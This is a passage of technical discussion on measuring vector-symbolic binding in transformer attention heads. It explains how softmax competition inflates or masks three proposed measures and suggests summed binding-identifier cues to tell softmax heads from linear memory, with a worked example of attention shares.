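Dhayalkar proposes three measures of how closely a model follows vector symbolic algebra. One of these, role–filler recoverability, tests whether a probe can recover a filler from its role after an experimenter has inserted both into the model. A sharp softmax lookup would score almost perfectly on this test without any binding, so competition between keys would inflate the score.

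Softmax would most distort the second measure, interference under superposition, which tracks how recovery declines as pairs become more numerous or more similar. If all the pairs are in one token's vector, a head gives them all the same weight. If each pair has its own token, the recovery curve depends on the score margin and the inverse temperature, and it can stay flat over a long range. Measuring the strength of the recovered filler as well as accuracy would distinguish a softmax head from a linear memory, because adding unrelated pairs weakens the filler only in the softmax head.

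The third measure, alignment with vector symbolic operators, is how well an operation such as convolution or a fixed permutation reproduces what a head does. If only the values vary in the data, every softmax head is exactly linear in them, and the measure can't detect the softmax competition. The data should therefore include new cues, particularly sums of cues that the experimenter has already tested separately.

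Binding identifiers offer a way to make such cues. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes an intervention that subtracts one identifier's average vector at the position of the question and adds the other's. It estimates these averages on half of the entities and tests them on the rest. The same procedure could add both identifiers' averages at once.

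A third pair would then distinguish the two kinds of read. Its tag should lie halfway between the other two tags. This is feasible because Feng and Steinhardt found that combinations of tags often work as tags. Suppose a query with the first identifier scores the three keys (6, 0, 3), and a query with the second scores them (0, 6, 3). The sum of the two queries then scores them (6, 6, 6).

| Read | First value | Second value | Halfway value |
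|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, average of two separate reads | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Softmax, one read with the summed cue | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Linear attention, average of two separate reads | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Linear attention, one read with the summed cue | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The entries are shares of the total weight. Under softmax, the halfway value's share rises from 5% to 33% when the cues are combined, while under linear attention it doesn't change. Averaging the two cues instead of adding them gives scores of (3, 3, 3) and the same shares, so the summed cue's greater length can't explain the result.

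The question should name someone who isn't in the list, because a listed name could act as a lexical pointer and favour one pair. The experimenter should also measure the shares at the output of the heads that retrieve the value, because the final softmax over the vocabulary turns added logits into multiplied probabilities. Even a perfectly linear head could appear to fail if the experimenter looked only at the model's answers.
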